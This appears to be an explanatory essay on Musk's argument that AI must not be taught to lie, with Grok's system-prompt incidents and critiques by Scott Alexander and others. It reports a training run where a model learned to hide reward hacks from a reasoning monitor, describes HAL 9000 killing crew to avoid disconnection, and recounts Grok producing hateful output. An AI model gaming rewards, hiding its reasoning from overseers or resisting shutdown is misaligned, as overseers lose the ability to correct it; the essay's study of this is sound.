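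In engine design, unlike in an exam, each choice trades weight against heat, cost and reliability, and engineers only find out whether they chose well when they fire the engine on a test stand. The evidence from 2026 on this kind of work is indirect. *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), from SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, reported that the company's August model scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was one point ahead. The company had trained its model on more "high-quality engineering data", but the other results it charted were for coding and office work. Three weeks earlier, Musk had said that SpaceX's data would "dramatically improve Grok's engineering capabilities", which implies he still saw a lot of room for improvement.

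He has since become more modest about how Grok compares with its competitors. In September he put Grok 4.7 roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0, but not with Opus 5.1, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) ("Musk: Grok 4.9 may match Astra/Fable, Grok 5 could achieve AGI"). On 10 November he wrote on X that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He predicted that Grok 5 could overtake it within months, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports. People rarely talk down a product they are about to release, so the admission is probably sincere, although Anthropic is one of SpaceX's biggest customers.

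Grok 4.8 was late by then. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that Musk partly blamed a rewrite of the company's training software in C and C++. *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026) reports that the model was still unreleased on 6 December. The best clue to a launch date was a pale "9" in the corner of a teaser image, which an X user took to mean 9 December.

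## The argument that a safe AI must not be taught to lie

Musk presented this argument as a response to his own forecast. If nearly all intelligence is going to be digital, he told Milken, people had better build AI so that it benefits humanity. Teslarati has the fullest quotation of what he thought this required, a "maximum truth-seeking AI". That is his term for an AI built to find out what is true and to say what it believes, even when that is unwelcome. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

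1. AI should benefit humanity.
2. To do that, it should seek the truth as far as possible.
3. Training an AI to say what it believes false works against this.
4. So nobody should train an AI that way, even where the truth is "politically incorrect".

The argument depends mostly on the step from truth to benefit, which Musk said little on stage to support. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said a "maximally curious" AI would favour humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred building a curious AI to programming morality into one, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. The Asia Business Daily reports that he mentioned curiosity alongside truth at the Milken conference too, so he probably still had that reason in mind.

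### HAL 9000

On stage, Musk based his argument on Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). According to Teslarati, he said that the computer HAL 9000 killed the astronauts because it had been forced to lie. In the film, HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. It knows that the purpose of the voyage is to investigate signs of alien intelligence, but the two astronauts who are awake do not. HAL reports a fault that doesn't exist, then kills one of them and three colleagues in hibernation.

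Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, gave much the same explanation in his novels. The film is less clear, because HAL starts killing only after it reads the astronauts' lips and learns that they may disconnect it, which looks more like self-defence.

Even in Clarke's account, HAL broke down because it was ordered both to report accurately and to keep a secret, and it couldn't do both. A computer with no commitment to honesty would have kept the secret without difficulty. The story is therefore at least as much a warning against giving contradictory instructions to a machine that controls life support as it is a warning against lying. It is also fiction, so it isn't evidence of how a trained AI would behave.

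### True beliefs, honest statements and good aims

Musk's argument runs together three properties that an AI can have separately: true beliefs, honesty and good aims.

Musk said that an AI should not be taught "to say things that are not true" and that it should say what it "believes to be true", which are different demands. An AI that invents a court case but has no sign that the case is fictitious has made a mistake, but it hasn't lied. An AI that praises a business plan it knows is hopeless has lied, although its beliefs are accurate. An AI that declines to discuss the plan has done neither, so a company that makes its chatbot avoid political topics isn't necessarily teaching it to lie.

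Training makes it harder to separate honesty from accuracy. A company can't directly reward an AI for saying what it believes, because nobody can reliably read its beliefs. Instead, the company rewards answers that its graders think are true. When the graders are wrong, an AI can get more reward by agreeing with them than by saying what it believes.

Neither accuracy nor honesty guarantees good aims. *Maximal curiousity is not useful*, an essay on a mirror of the forum LessWrong, points out that people mostly value truth because it helps them make useful predictions, and so reach goals they already have. A poisoner needs to know the correct dose as much as a doctor does. Any capable AI will need many true beliefs, whatever its goals.

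### The fruit fly objection

The blogger Scott Alexander made the main objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), within days of xAI's launch. Many scientists find fruit flies fascinating, he wrote, but their interest seldom benefits the flies. An AI that found people interesting might want to see them suffer as well as flourish, perhaps with half of humanity as a control group. It might learn all it wanted about happy people and move on. Or it might decide that studying simulated people would take fewer resources than leaving real societies intact.

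Alexander also doubted that anyone could build such an AI on purpose. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals produce that behaviour during training. One of his examples is an AI whose goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It would explore eagerly while weak, but once powerful enough it might destroy the solar system, because it can be completely certain about empty space.

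Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because Musk could then order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. If Musk made curiosity its basic goal, he couldn't take that back. Alexander did share Musk's unease about building one culture's morality into AI, and he thought understanding the universe was an admirable goal, as long as it wasn't the whole safety plan.

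*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a harsher version. It grants that Musk is complaining about something real, since companies do train chatbots to be evasive to protect their brands. But it argues that training an AI to seek the truth doesn't make it care about truth, and that a superintelligence that cared about truth above everything else would be lethal, because keeping people happy and free is an inefficient way to produce truths.

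These objections are strong against the idea that curiosity or truth-seeking is a sufficient goal for an AI, but much weaker against the narrower rule that nobody should teach an AI to lie. Alexander's own plan needs honesty too, because an order-following AI that lies about what it is doing is hard to stop in time.

### Why honesty could still make AI safer

The best defence of Musk's rule is that people can check and correct an honest system more easily. If an AI with bad aims answers truthfully when its developers ask what it is planning, they can retrain it or shut it down. This defence doesn't assume that truthfulness makes an AI kind, but it does depend on people asking the right questions while they can still act on the answers.

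Some experimental evidence supports this. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers at OpenAI used one model to read another's reasoning and look for cheating on programming tasks. *CoT Monitoring* reports that this could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs, and that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model.

Google has since given an example of how training can ruin this kind of check. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safety work on its new model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage of the full safety report. The passage concerns reward hacking, which is earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but does nothing else. In a small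 training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

By the end of training, the model used 61% fewer words associated with hacking. But signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair measure of how often the model cheated, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably responsible.

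Nobody told this model to lie. It learned to stop disclosing its shortcuts because disclosing them reduced its reward, so Musk's rule needs to cover more than explicit instructions to deceive. The result is much better evidence for the rule than HAL is. It also counts against the idea that honesty leads to good behaviour, because at the start of training the model openly discussed nearly nine out of ten of its hacks and still used them.

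### What happened when xAI tried it

Grok is a natural test of the argument because Musk controls it and xAI promotes it as truth-seeking. Most of the evidence concerns its system prompt, the instructions that xAI places before each conversation and can change quickly without retraining the model.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation found that someone had instructed it to ignore sources naming Musk or Donald Trump. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, said Musk wasn't involved, and said the company had reversed the change. Telling an AI to disregard evidence against its owner is very close to what Musk had warned against at the Milken conference. But users noticed the instruction quickly because Grok revealed its instructions. In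 a since-deleted post quoted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025), Babuschkin said this was deliberate because xAI believed users should be able to see what it was asking Grok to do.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. It promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review.

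The worst episode came in July. Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. Some replies were plainly false, including a claim that second-hand smoke isn't real. Around the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok in its published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported that the prompt also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted insinuations about people with Jewish surnames.

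*If Anyone Builds It* and many news reports linked this to the published line about political incorrectness. In its apology, xAI (2025) instead said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added old instructions to the prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. After testing them, the company blamed three. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, xAI said, they led Grok to ignore its core values and reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

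xAI is an interested party, and it gave no figures from its tests. Its explanation does fit Musk's own remark that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". If it is right, Grok's main fault was that it echoed its users, which is nearly the opposite of seeking the truth. Yet the same block of instructions also described Grok as a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" ("based" is slang for being unapologetically oneself). Calling a model truth-seeking in its prompt evidently didn't make it so.

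Publishing a prompt helps people check an AI only if the AI is actually using it. Willison noted that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts on GitHub, so outsiders couldn't have spotted the problem there in advance, either.

Grok 4, released on 9 July, had another problem. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, though nothing in its official prompt told it to. According to Willison (2025), xAI explained that when users asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what Musk or the company had said. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI conceded this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and instructed Grok to rely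 on independent analysis. Users had found the searches in the log of the model's reasoning, so in this case openness helped expose the problem, as its defenders hope it will.

The New York Times ran a more systematic test, which The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used over time. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, though it still leaned left on subjects such as abortion. On 8 July Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite", and three days later it said there were two. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave more neutral answers.

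A move to the right isn't necessarily a move away from the truth. But Musk wants an AI to say what it believes, and two contradictory answers can't both be what it believes. If a few sentences in the prompt can reverse an answer, either the model has no settled belief on the question or at least one prompt is making it say something it doesn't believe. xAI still kept the approach, and by mid-July it again allowed politically incorrect claims. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of one prompt from that month, required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" for them.

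### Musk on risk and regulation

Musk's concern about lying comes from a long-standing belief that AI could be catastrophic. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. When he launched xAI that July, he said he would still pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 he said that "having a referee is a good thing", according to the Euronews report on Nordot. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% to 20%, but said the good outcome was still more likely.

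Two months later, on the Milken stage, he warned that AI without safety measures could destroy civilisation, according to The Asia Business Daily. But he said more about the dangers of regulation. Lawmakers and agencies add rules every year, he said, and since laws outlive the people who make them, "eventually, everything will be illegal". He thought California had almost reached that point. Khorram quotes him as saying that historically it had taken a war to clear away old regulation, that he would prefer not to have one, and that governments needed a "garbage collection process" instead. In computing, garbage collection automatically frees memory that a program no longer needs.

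Musk's criticism of the build-up of rules needn't conflict with his support for a pause and a referee, though Euronews saw a contrast. He was talking about rules in general, with California's high-speed railway as his example, and someone who wants fewer rules for railways can still want more for a technology that might kill everyone. He showed this in August 2024, when he wrote on X that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Most of the industry opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

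His position in 2026 is harder to reconcile with the earlier one. At the G20 meeting that September, he argued that governments should make emerging technologies "default legal" rather than "default illegal", and that heavy regulation, especially in the European Union, slows innovation and favours established companies over startups. AI was one of the technologies under discussion. The exact wording is uncertain because the source, *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (SmokingJoe, 2026), is a forum post that reproduces a summary of the video. "Default legal" is a reasonable rule for most products, because a government can ban them after the first accidents, but it is a poor rule for a technology with a 10% chance of ending humanity, because no one would survive to ban it.

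Musk still supports some oversight. In 2026 he proposed that AI companies review each other's models. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them, although they might agree to be lenient with each other.

He has also sounded more fatalistic, and his advice in one interview that year was to "enjoy the ride". That fits what he said in 2023, when he gave up on a pause because he thought nobody could bring one about. He has fairly consistently said that AI is dangerous and that somebody other than its developer should check it, but he now wants the checker to have less power. The referee he asked for in 2023 could presumably have stopped a company's work, whereas a competitor's review leaves that decision with the company.
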